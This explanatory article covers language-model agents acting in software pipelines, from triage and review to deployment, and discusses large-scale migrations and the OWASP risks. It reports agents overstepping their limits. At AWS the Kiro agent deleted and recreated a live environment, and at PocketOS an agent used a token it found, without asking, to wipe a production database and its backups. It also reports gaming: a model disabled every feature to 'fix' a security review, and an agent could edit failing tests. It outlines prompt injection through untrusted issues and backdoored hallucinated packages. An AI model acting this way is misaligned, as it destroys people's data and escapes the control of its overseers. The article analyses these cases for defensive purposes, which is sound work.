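# Language-model agents that act in later stages of a software pipeline: when this is warranted and what can go wrong

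## How language-model agents came to act inside software pipelines

A software pipeline is the mostly automatic series of steps that takes a change to a program from proposal, through building, testing and release, to the systems people use. Programmers call the automatic part CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment. Servers build, test and release each change as it arrives, whereas teams once shipped a large batch every few months. For most of their history, pipelines consisted of fixed scripts and people. Since about 2023, some have also included agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools. An agent can open files, run commands and call other systems, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

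Most agents in pipelines still sort bug reports and comment on code, but some merge changes or deploy them to live servers. How risky this is depends on what the agent has permission to do, who can influence it, what checks its work, and whether anyone can undo the result.

### One change, from bug report to running service

Suppose a user finds that a program crashes when it opens an empty file. The user files an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. Somebody then has to label the issue, check whether it repeats an older one and pass it to the right person. Developers call this triage, and agents now do a good deal of it. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, searched a large sample of projects on the code-hosting platform GitHub for workflows, the files of automatic steps that GitHub runs when some event occurs. They found 9,265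 current workflows that involve a coding agent, and classed 34.4% of them as triage. (They inferred the task from the file, so the percentages are rough.)

Next, someone writes a fix and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code. Developers often have an agent write the fix while they sit at the keyboard. The pipeline itself started an agent to write code much less often, in only 5.7% of the workflows. The most common job, at 38.4%, was review, in which the agent reads a pull request and comments on it. Meanwhile, a server builds the program and runs its tests, and if a test fails, an agent may rerun it or propose a repair.

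If all goes well, a maintainer merges the change into the main code, and agents have started to do this too. At a 2026 conference in London, Arthur Viegers of Cursor, which makes coding agents, said that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60–70% of their low-risk pull requests with no developer time, according to a summary by the event's host, the web-hosting company Vercel. A two-line change to authentication still goes to a person. This is a vendor's remark about other firms, and the summary does not define "low-risk", so it is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

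After the merge, a release job packages the program and publishes it under a new version number, and a deployment job installs it on the servers that customers reach. An agent can start these jobs too. Vercel advertises that an agent with its tools can write code, open a pull request, check the result at a temporary web address and ship to production with no human involved. Once the service is running, agents also read its logs and look for the cause of faults. Vercel's own agent for this work has tighter limits. It can trace an incident to the deployment that caused it, but by default it can only read, and a person approves any fix.

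### Advice, proposals and actions

The same model can advise, propose or act in a software pipeline. When it advises, it writes that a certain line looks wrong, and a person may or may not fix it. When it proposes, it prepares the corrected line as a pull request, which does not change the main code until someone approves it. When it acts, its own request to merge, deploy or delete takes effect.

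The line between proposing a change and acting directly is a little blurry. Opening a pull request usually starts the tests, which run code from the proposal, and filing an issue can trigger a second agent that reads issues. People who design pipelines therefore have to ask what else a proposal will trigger. The distinction is still important because it reflects whether anyone gets a chance to stop a mistake before it matters.

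If a model in a chat window writes a database command that deletes every table a company has, the result is a wrong answer that a person can read and ignore. The result is different when software runs the command automatically. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that ranks software risks, gives the example of an application that lets users ask for database queries in ordinary language and then runs whatever query the model produces. A user asks for a query that deletes all the tables, and the application runs it without any check. The text could be identical in both cases, but here it goes to a component that has a working login and runs any well-formed command.

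A pipeline connects many such components. A merge starts a build, a successful build may start a release, and customers' own systems may download the release overnight. Each step checks only what somebody wrote it to check, typically that the tests pass. An early mistake can therefore pass through several steps before anyone reads it, and in some organisations nobody reads it at all. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, which show that merges with no review rose by 31.3%. That figure covers changes by people as well as by agents, and the data do not link unreviewed changes to later failures. But the increase does suggest that it is less safe than it used to be to assume a reviewer will catch a mistake.

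### What an agent holds, and who can steer it

To act on a system, an agent needs a credential, which is a token, key or role that lets whoever holds it do things there. A deployment server responds to a valid key in the same way whether it comes from a script, an employee, an agent or a thief. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in GitHub workflows can commonly use a token for the repository, run commands on the machine that executes the workflow, and post comments that all contributors see. In some configurations they can also start further workflows.

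The traditional remedy is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. A triage agent, for example, needs to read issues and add labels, but not to push code or publish packages. Judging from the workflow files, developers seem to have thought more about who can start an agent than about what it can do. Among workflows that start from an issue or a comment, Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% restrict who can trigger the agent, while only 19% explicitly declare what its token may do. The rest rely on default permissions, which may be narrow or broad.

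Restricting who can start the agent also protects less than it seems to, because a trusted maintainer can trigger an agent that then reads a stranger's text. That text may contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Anyone can open an issue or a pull request on a public project, so someone with no credentials can try to use the agent's. Isbarov and colleagues, who tested such attacks in live workflows, point to a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending information out. An agent that reviews outside contributions can easily have all three.

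OWASP has two easily confused categories for how a model's output leads to damage. Improper output handling means that a later component accepts the model's output without enough checking. The database example belongs here, and so would a release script that pastes a model-written title straight into a command. Excessive agency concerns what the developer allows the agent to do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. It traces the problem to too much functionality (a tool for reading documents that can also delete them), too many permissions (a database login meant for reading that can also write) or too much autonomy (deletion with no confirmation). A triage agent whose token can push code has excessive agency even if every downstream component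 checks its input perfectly.

The definition is useful because it can be applied without knowing why the model failed. Developers need much the same limits to guard against a mistake as against a successful attack, so OWASP advises them to have the downstream system, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed.

Practitioners have come to take excessive agency more seriously. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it rose from sixth to third in the list of LLM risks OWASP published in August 2026. Improper output handling fell to tenth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach public databases. This may well be right,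 but it is hard to test, because the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the risk. The case for taking excessive agency seriously does not depend on this argument. In a statement OWASP (2026) published with the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

### From repair bots to recurring agents

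Automatic repair in pipelines is older than the current language models. In 2017 and 2018, researchers ran Repairnator, a bot that monitored thousands of builds of open-source Java programs. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) describes how the bot reproduced each failed build on its own machine, then ran several repair programs to search for a patch. When it found one, a member of the team reviewed it and, if it resembled something a human might write, sent it as a pull request to the project's developers, who decided whether to accept it.

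On 12 January 2018, a build failed at about 12:30 p.m. The repair bot Repairnator detected the failure at 1:08 and had a patch by 1:18. A team member checked the patch at 1:35, and the developer merged it with thanks at 2:10. Over about six months, the bot processed 6,173 failures and the team proposed 12 patches. Developers accepted five of them, starting with this one, which is fewer than one for every thousand failures.

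That bot had no authority to merge anything, and two people had to approve its patches before they reached the main code. The developers did not know that they were reviewing a machine's work, since the team submitted the patches under the name of an invented engineer, Luc Esape. It used a human name because earlier research had found that people accept contributions from bots less readily than identical ones from humans. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, warn of the opposite problem, that reviewers may now place unwarranted trust in what agents produce.

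Language models made the repair tools far more flexible. ChatRepair fixes bugs through a dialogue that uses test results as feedback, and RepairAgent plans its own steps, gathering information and revising its patch as it goes. People still made the final decision on merging. In 2023, projects also began to run model-based reviewers such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit from their workflows.

In 2025 and 2026, teams began to give agents recurring jobs instead of asking for one fix at a time. A developer describes the job in ordinary language and attaches it to a schedule or an event. GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, turns a text file of instructions and settings into a workflow that GitHub can run. Its share of the newly agentic workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues detected rose from 0.4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26.6% in the third quarter of 2026. These files tend to be longer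 than a casual prompt. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of 556.5 words across 1,248 of them. An unclear sentence in such a file can affect every run until someone corrects it.

Their leading example comes from the project that maintains the .NET runtime, which runs programs written in C# and related languages. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failed tests and files issues about them. Another reads those issues and tries to repair the fault, then opens a draft pull request or, if it can't establish a fix, asks the people responsible for that part of the code. Once a day, a third agent reviews the other two agents' work and the maintainers' reactions, and proposes edits to the instructions for the whole process. For example, after maintainers rejected an attempt to alter a cryptography test, it proposed a rule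 that such cases should go to the experts, which people reviewed and merged. Repairnator had no similar step in which an agent suggests how agents should behave in future.

### How many pipelines use agents

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a workflow. About 2,200 files referred to OpenAI's equivalent and about 1,600 to Google's. A reference in a file does not show whether or how often the agent runs.

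The more systematic count is smaller. Ogenrwot and colleagues selected 196,938 repositories with at least 300 commits (recorded changes) and recent activity, without regard to whether they used agents. In early October 2026, 4,598 of these, or about 2.3%, had an agentic workflow. This sample leaves out the small and inactive projects that a search of all public code can include, so the two counts do not conflict. Despite the growth in adoption, the researchers estimate that 44% of adopting repositories no longer have a detectable agentic workflow a year later. Some of those probably moved the agent to a shared file elsewhere, which looks like removal in the data.

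The reported numbers are much larger for deployment. In June 2026 Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months before, and it reported a share above 50% again in September. Vercel profits from this trend, though it can also count the deployments directly. The bigger problem is that the total includes previews, as paddo points out. Vercel builds a preview, a trial copy with its own web address, for every recorded change, and agents generate a lot of them. The figure therefore shows who starts changes on one platform, but not what share of the software that customers use went live at an agent's request.

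### Authority within a run and authority over the rules

The number of agents is a poor measure of how much power they have. In May 2026, Barnes and colleagues proposed a useful distinction between data-plane and control-plane authority. Data-plane authority is permission to act within one run of the pipeline, for example to write a patch or rerun a test. Control-plane authority is permission to change the pipeline's own rules: its workflow files, its deployment policy, the thresholds at which it reverses a release, or the approvals it requires. Deleting an approval requirement affects every later change, including changes by people who don't know the rule is gone, while a bad patch spoils only one.

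Barnes and colleagues then looked at research prototypes and at products from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon, Google and several smaller vendors. None of the publicly documented systems they examined gave an agent control-plane authority without human approval. They say they did not attempt a systematic review, so this finding covers only the examples they selected. They also relied partly on vendors' documentation, which may be incomplete or biased by marketing. Nobody has surveyed what companies do privately with their own pipelines.

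The .NET project is consistent with the finding. Its third agent proposes changes to the instructions in workflow files, which is control-plane work, but a person has to merge them. The automatic merges that Viegers described are harder to classify. No agent there rewrites the merge rule, but if the agent also rates the risk of each change, as Viegers envisages, its rating determines whether a human looks at the change. That gives the agent much of the effect of control-plane authority, even though it edits no policy files.

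Agents can do harm in the data plane too. An agent can delete a production database, and the customer records in it, without altering any approval requirement. Barnes and colleagues' claim that confining agents to the data plane keeps current systems safe seems too strong unless someone has also limited what an agent can destroy in a single run.

Their concern about drift is more persuasive. A team lets an agent write patches, and the patches are good. Later the team lets it edit a workflow file because a fix requires it, and then a deployment threshold. Each extension looks reasonable at the time, but together they can move control over releases from people to agents without anyone having decided to do this.

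## Routine upgrades and migrations, where tests can judge the result

The strongest case for letting agents act in a pipeline comes from maintenance. Almost every program relies on packages that other people wrote, and those packages keep changing. When one has a security hole, someone has to install the repaired version (an upgrade). Occasionally someone also has to move the code to a different framework or data format (a migration). This work is dull and there is a lot of it. The program should also behave the same afterwards, so developers can mostly check the new version with the tests they wrote for the old one.

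### Larson's security alerts

*Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* describes a small case at Will Larson's company, which has to fix known vulnerabilities within set deadlines. Larson, who runs software teams, used to check a dashboard from time to time. If a finding was close to its deadline, he either fixed it himself or looked for the team that owned the code. He wanted the process to work without him.

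The task starts with Dependabot, a GitHub service that compares a project's packages with a list of known vulnerabilities. When it finds a match, it automatically messages the company's agent framework. In Larson's first version, an agent then decided whether the alert was serious enough to deal with, worked out who should do so, and posted the result in a Slack channel. After Larson switched from GPT 4.1 to GPT 5.4, the agent became quite good at finding the right people. It looked for a file listing the code's owners and checked who had recently changed the repository.

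The agent failed at what looks like the easiest part, passing on only critical alerts. Every alert comes with a severity rating, and Larson revised the prompt repeatedly, putting some instructions in capitals, but the agent still let through some alerts rated high and occasionally one rated medium. A stray Slack message does little damage, but people soon lose patience with false alarms. Larson held off on a wider rollout because he knew the complaints would come to him.

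He could have added a check that blocked any message mentioning a lower severity. He thought this would work but found it unsatisfying, so he had Claude rewrite the process to run in ordinary code. A script now reads the severity and drops the alerts that nobody needs to act on. Code groups the rest by repository and passes each group to an agent whose only job is to find the right people. A second agent writes the Slack message.

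Larson reports that the new version works 100% of the time, but he doesn't say how many alerts that covers. The claim is more convincing for the filter than for the rest, because a script that compares a rating with the word "critical" gives the same answer every time. An agent can still pick the wrong owner, and then somebody has to forward the message.

These agents had not yet patched anything when Larson wrote. He planned to have agents write the fixes next, with a person reviewing each one before it deployed automatically. His company already handled Dependabot's pull requests this way, but in his experience they fell far short of solving every problem. His account therefore provides good evidence about how to divide up a recurring job, but little about whether agents write good patches.

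### When ordinary code should take over

Larson recommends the same approach for other recurring tasks. He first lets an agent run the whole task and watches what happens, because nobody yet knows which steps it involves or which are hard. Then he moves the steps into code one at a time, until the model handles only the parts that need judgement. To make the switch, he gives a coding agent some logs from recent runs, the old prompt and brief instructions, and usually has a working replacement in a few minutes.

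Moving a decision from a model into a script makes it faster and cheaper to run, but the bigger gain is reliability. A model interprets its instructions afresh on every run, and may interpret them oddly one time in fifty. A script repeats its mistakes consistently, so a developer can find them and fix them for good. Using a script also removes an opening for prompt injection, because it won't follow instructions written in an alert, such as one to treat "medium" as "critical".

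Fixed code also has drawbacks, which Spotify encountered before it had any agents. Its Fleet Management system runs small programs across the company's repositories to edit source code and open pull requests. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that this system has produced about half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. It worked very well for simple edits, but the program for the seemingly simple job of updating Java packages grew to more than 20,000 lines as engineers handled special cases. Only a few teams had the skill and time to write more ambitious programs.

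In February 2025 Spotify therefore began trying the reverse of Larson's last step, replacing the program that edits the code with an agent that follows a prompt. The rest of the system is unchanged and still chooses the repositories, opens the pull requests, gets them reviewed and merges them.

Larson started with an agent and Spotify with scripts, but they ended up with much the same design, in which ordinary code decides what runs and in what order, and a model handles the step where the cases vary too much to list. Engineers can roughly identify such steps by how often a script needs a new exception. If it hasn't needed one for months, a model would add only cost and variation. If it needs several a week, the engineers are probably trying to write rules for something that takes judgement.

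Security patching needs judgement more often than one might expect. Johner's talk *Giving a Patching Agent Production Access Without Giving It the Keys* (2026, transcribed by AI Engineer) describes PatchPilot, an agent that patches packages across thousands of repositories. Ordinary update bots read a project's list of packages and raise a version number. Johner points out that they miss vulnerable components in the operating-system image or in files that the build downloads. PatchPilot uses a model for the judgement these cases need. To limit what a hijacked agent could reach, it keeps the model away from steps that need special permissions and tests the patched software inside a small virtual machine.

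### Volume and time saved at Spotify, Stripe and Google

By November 2025, Spotify's teams had merged more than 1,500 pull requests from Honk, the company's agent. Many made changes that were too hard for the old scripts, such as moving data-processing jobs to a new framework version that breaks old code. The tool that runs the agent also checks code style and has another model judge the change. Spotify says the agent saves 60–90% of the time it would take to write the code by hand, but doesn't explain how it measured this or whether it counted the reviewers' time. Anthropic, which makes the model behind Honk, uses the top of that range in the headline of its customer page, *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK*. The page also reports more than 650 merged pull requests a month.

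Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged over 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most of them with no human involved. That total covers everything Fleet Management has done over several years, including all the simple edits by fixed scripts, so it is not a count of agents' work. It does show that a company can merge routine changes on a huge scale without anyone reading them. It doesn't show whether this is equally safe when a model wrote the change, because an agent may act differently on the next repository, whereas a script that worked on 500 will do the same thing again.

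Spotify also published a case that shows more clearly where an agent succeeded and where it struggled. The company was retiring some datasets about its users, so roughly 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data on a schedule) had to switch to new versions of the datasets. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* estimates that the agent, Honk, saved ten weeks of engineering work. According to ZenML's summary of the project, *Background Coding Agents for Large-Scale Dataset Migrations* (2026), the agent produced 240 pull requests. It did well with two frameworks in which most pipelines look alike, but had trouble with a third, Scio, whose pipelines are less standardised. Another summary, on daily.dev, reports that one lesson Spotify drew was that the agent needs automated tests to check its own work.

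The payments company Stripe supervises its agents even less while they work. Stripe's *Minions* describes agents that take a task, often from a Slack message, and try to complete it in one go. When Stripe first wrote about them in February 2026, it was merging over 1,000 pull requests a week that contained no human-written code. Ten days later it reported 1,300. People review all of these pull requests, but nobody has to approve an agent's commands while it is working. According to pkm-wiki's *Minions*, a set of notes on Stripe's second post, Stripe gives the agents broad permissions because they run on cloud machines sealed off from the rest of the company. The agents also follow "blueprints", workflows in which fixed steps alternate with steps that a model handles, which is close to what Larson arrived at.

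Neither Stripe nor Spotify has given an acceptance rate for these agents. *Inside the Software Factory*, a compilation by the software vendor Port, lists the numbers Stripe has published: pull requests per week, the number of tools the agents can use, the size of the test suite and the limit on rounds of automatic testing. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether the 1,300 merged changes came from 1,400 tries or from 5,000. If there were 5,000, engineers would be spending much of their time reading work they throw away, and the saving would be much smaller than the number of merged changes suggests.

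Google's evidence is weaker, though its projects are larger. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that agents and engineers together had completed a "particularly complex" migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier (quoted in Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) notes that such claims are nearly impossible to check. Pichai was also describing a single migration, and he had a strong interest in choosing a successful one.

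Google's agents are helping to translate old C and C++ code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the largest project covers more than 800,000 lines of an operating-system kernel. Before deploying any of the rewritten code, Google audits it both automatically and manually and runs it in emulation.

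### Why these tasks suit agents

The tasks that went well were narrow, had tests that could reject a bad result, were easy to undo, and came in large batches of similar cases.

A narrow task makes strange behaviour easy to spot. If an agent only has to replace one function call with another, a simple rule can flag any change that also touches the login code. A vague request allows many more kinds of change, so strange behaviour is harder to spot. Willison (2026) quotes a game developer whose team asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, after which everything stopped working. The model had disabled every feature, which in a sense did make the product more secure, and had marked each one to be turned back on when the fixes were done.

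Tests work well for maintenance because people usually decided what most of the correct behaviour should be, and wrote tests for it, years before the upgrade. For a new feature, someone still has to do this, and if the agent writes both the feature and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. The protection also depends on the quality of the tests. A pipeline with no tests accepts any change that builds, and an agent with permission to edit the tests can change or delete a failing test instead of fixing the code.

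A developer can usually undo a merge easily with another commit, but its effects may be harder to undo. If a migrated data pipeline writes wrong totals for a week, restoring the old code stops new errors but leaves a week of bad data, and perhaps decisions based on it. Pichai has offered a fall in Google's rollbacks, the cases where developers restore an earlier version, as a sign that AI improves code. He said in October 2026 that they had fallen by a third, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The fall is encouraging but hard to interpret, because rollbacks include only faults that somebody noticed and chose to reverse, and Google changed much else over the same period.

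Spending two days on a good prompt and good checks is worthwhile for a batch of 500 repositories, but not for one. The first few results also show what the prompt is missing. But a mistake in the prompt can be repeated across the batch, and 240 pull requests with the same subtle error look reassuringly consistent to a reviewer. A team can limit this risk by merging a handful first and leaving them in use for a while before releasing the rest.

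Very large migrations lose some of these advantages. In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, looked at attempts to have agents rewrite it in Rust. In a passage that Willison quotes, Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C that became 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. Meanwhile, curl itself had merged over 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites had. A small upgrade can merge before the code around it changes much, but a rewrite has to catch up with the original and then keep up with it. Tests that existed when the rewrite started can't check for later fixes.

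### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A maintainer may have good reasons to turn down an agent's change even when the task is narrow, the tests are thorough and the change passes them all. Weale, Yang and Biernat (October 2026) give an unusually frank example in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. They asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to speed up the company's own Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, without changing how it behaves for users.

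In a first run of about two hours, the agent found real improvements, but it also subtly altered a public data format and ran only 216 of the project's nearly 17,000 tests. The team then added its contributor guidelines to the repository and started again. This time the agent worked alone for 11 hours. It read 12 guideline files before changing any code, caught a bug in its own work three minutes before the run ended, and reran all 16,892 tests. It then proposed six optimisations across 32 files.

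The reviewers shipped two of the six changes and rejected four. The two they shipped cut the framework's preparation time in long sessions by about 40% and made it load 21% faster. But if the test suite had been the only check, presumably all six would have shipped. This was a single run, and performance work is harder than a routine upgrade. Still, few projects have 17,000 tests and written guidelines, so most teams would have less to judge changes by than Google did.

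Tests check what a program does in the situations somebody thought of. A maintainer also has to ask whether the next person will understand the code, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether it brings in something dangerous. The last question matters for upgrades because models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker who notices can publish a real package under the invented name. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the programmer Steve Yegge describes how such a package can do what the agent needs, so that the project builds and passes its tests, while also containing a backdoor. A fixed list of approved packages would stop this attack, which more tests of the same kind would miss.

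Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to measure the gap between correct and acceptable code. Its benchmark, presented in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), measures whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains the grading in an early version. An agent gets a copy of a real open-source project and one issue to fix. Its patch is graded using tests the agent never saw and a maintainer's written criteria, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's own conventions.

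In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition had released the month before. This was the best result in Anthropic's comparison, but it means that one of the strongest models available still falls well short of maintainers' standards on this test.

The benchmark uses hard issues, each different from the last, while Spotify's agent makes much the same change hundreds of times. Real maintainers can also ask for corrections and merge the second attempt. The benchmark's finding that half of the changes were unfit to merge therefore can't be assumed to hold for agent-written upgrades in general. The score is more relevant to a team that has had good results from merging upgrades automatically and now wants to do the same with ordinary bug fixes. Tests may pass in both cases, but for bug fixes they are much weaker evidence that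 a maintainer would want the change.

Figures from Google DeepMind also suggest that people remain closely involved in most code changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the details. AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes in September 2026 still needed a human to steer or contribute. Engineers handed the other 11.9% of pull requests entirely to AI, up from 7.5% in April, and a person still checks those before release.

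The 88% presumably includes changes where an engineer corrected the agent once as well as those where an engineer wrote half of the code, so it is not a failure rate. It also covers DeepMind's code in general, and an AI laboratory probably does more unfamiliar work than a company upgrading its Java packages. Results at OpenAI vary a lot with the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. A company-wide average is therefore a poor guide to any one routine task, and a team would do better to measure its own acceptance rate for each type of change.

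Developers disagree about how to respond to the gap. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wants a higher bar for production code written by Claude than for code written by people. In a post that Willison quotes, Cherny lists the automatic checks Anthropic uses to enforce it, including style rules, daily runs that feed programs unexpected input, and automated security reviews. The database project SQLite accepts no agent-written code, according to a policy Willison reported in May 2026. It does accept bug reports from agents if they include a test case that reproduces the fault, and it welcomes patches as illustrations of a possible fix.

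## Two agents that deleted production systems: AWS in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

An agent that works directly on a cloud system may be able to delete something within seconds, without the tests and review that can stop a bad package upgrade. In December 2025 an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reportedly deleted a system that customers were using. In April 2026 another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. There is no sign of an attacker in either case. Both agents were apparently trying to finish an ordinary job, with more access than anyone had meant them to have.

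### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and a system that customers use then went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to a summary by The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the service ran. Amazon later posted an internal postmortem about an outage of its cost management features.

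Kiro's plan to delete the environment and build it again might have been sensible for a test system. Cloud engineers often describe their systems in files from which software can rebuild them, and rebuilding a test system can be quicker than finding the one setting that is wrong. With a live system, customers have no service until the rebuild finishes, and anything the files leave out may not come back.

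AWS's coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. But this time it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

Inherited credentials like these are convenient because an engineer can start an agent without setting up a separate account for it, but they make the agent's requests to the servers indistinguishable from the engineer's. If AWS applied the two-person rule to changes from Kiro, but those changes reached the servers as changes from an engineer with a powerful role, the rule would not have been triggered. This would explain why there was no second approval, though Amazon has not confirmed it.

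Amazon replied to the Financial Times the next day. It blamed "user error", a misconfigured role, and said AI was not the cause. The disruption was limited to one of the company's 39 regions and to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China, and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

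The two accounts of the December outage are compatible on its scope and duration. A cost-reporting tool can fail in one region for 13 hours, and Amazon didn't give a different duration in its statement. But the accounts contradict each other about a second incident. Several employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools, had also been involved in an outage. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Outsiders can't settle this without the internal records, so only the December outage is safe to use as evidence.

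### User error and agent error

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because both mistakes were necessary for the outage. AWS would have refused Kiro's request to delete the environment if the role had been narrower, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a more cautious repair. "Coincidence" would be a fair word if an AI tool had happened to be running while something else broke the service, but not if the agent chose the deletion. Amazon doesn't address in its statement whether it did.

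Amazon also argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. An engineer with that role could indeed have deleted the environment. But the agent is irrelevant only if an engineer would have been about as likely to do so, and Amazon gives no evidence of that. People who run a service usually know who depends on it and expect to answer for an outage, whereas an agent may know only what is in its instructions and what it looks up.

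The dispute about blame makes little difference to the remedy. Amazon says it has introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This review can prevent mistakes by engineers as well as agents, but the protection is incomplete because the reviewer approves access rather than each action. Once a colleague has agreed that an engineer needs to work on the live system, an agent using that engineer's role could still delete it.

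A similar argument broke out in March 2026, after the Financial Times suggested that AI-written code had caused several outages at Amazon's online shop. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, but admitted that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

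Here the tool only advised, and a person made the change. That should be safer because the engineer could have checked the advice first, although people who ask for advice often don't know enough to spot a wrong answer. An engineer who read the outdated wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed that the page was years old, which a confident summary can easily leave out.

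Removing the agent's permissions would have prevented the Kiro outage, but not the outage at the shop, where the tool apparently didn't need any permissions. Limiting how much damage one engineer's account can do would have helped in both cases.

### How PocketOS lost its database

The PocketOS deletion, on Friday 24 April 2026, is better documented because the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Cursor's agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them.

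The agent couldn't log in to something it needed because of a credential mismatch. Without asking Crane, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from its cloud provider, Railway. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove the web domains of PocketOS's services.

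The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out immediately. The volume held the live database and Railway's backups of the volume, so the backups were deleted too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

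Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent so much access. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes his answer: "Didn’t give it access, it found it." This is a fair defence against the charge of recklessness, but it doesn't reduce the risk, because an agent that can read a developer's files can use any working key it finds in them. At AWS, an administrator could in principle have looked up the operator's role to see what Kiro could do, whereas at PocketOS someone would have had to search the files for forgotten tokens and then find out what each one allowed.

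Teams can prevent an agent from finding credentials by keeping keys in a separate store that it can't read, or by running it on a machine that holds none. Stripe's sealed-off cloud machines partly serve this purpose. Telling the agent not to use keys it finds is a weaker measure, because the keys still work.

### What Railway's token and interface allowed

Crane complains that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, one project or even one environment within a project, but Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

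Abdelwahab is right about the options, but they don't fully address Crane's concern. The narrower tokens restrict only where a token works, and Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane presumably needed to manage domains for the live service, and a token for the live environment might have been able to delete the live volume too. He needed a token that could only edit domains. Railway does offer permissions that specific, but it designed them for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

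Railway's API also lacked a protection that its website had. When a customer deleted a volume on the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, during which the customer could change their mind, but when a program sent the same request by the older route that the agent used, the deletion was immediate and final. Immediate deletion made some sense for scripts that somebody had written and tested beforehand, but it makes much less sense for an agent, which may send a request that nobody had thought of.

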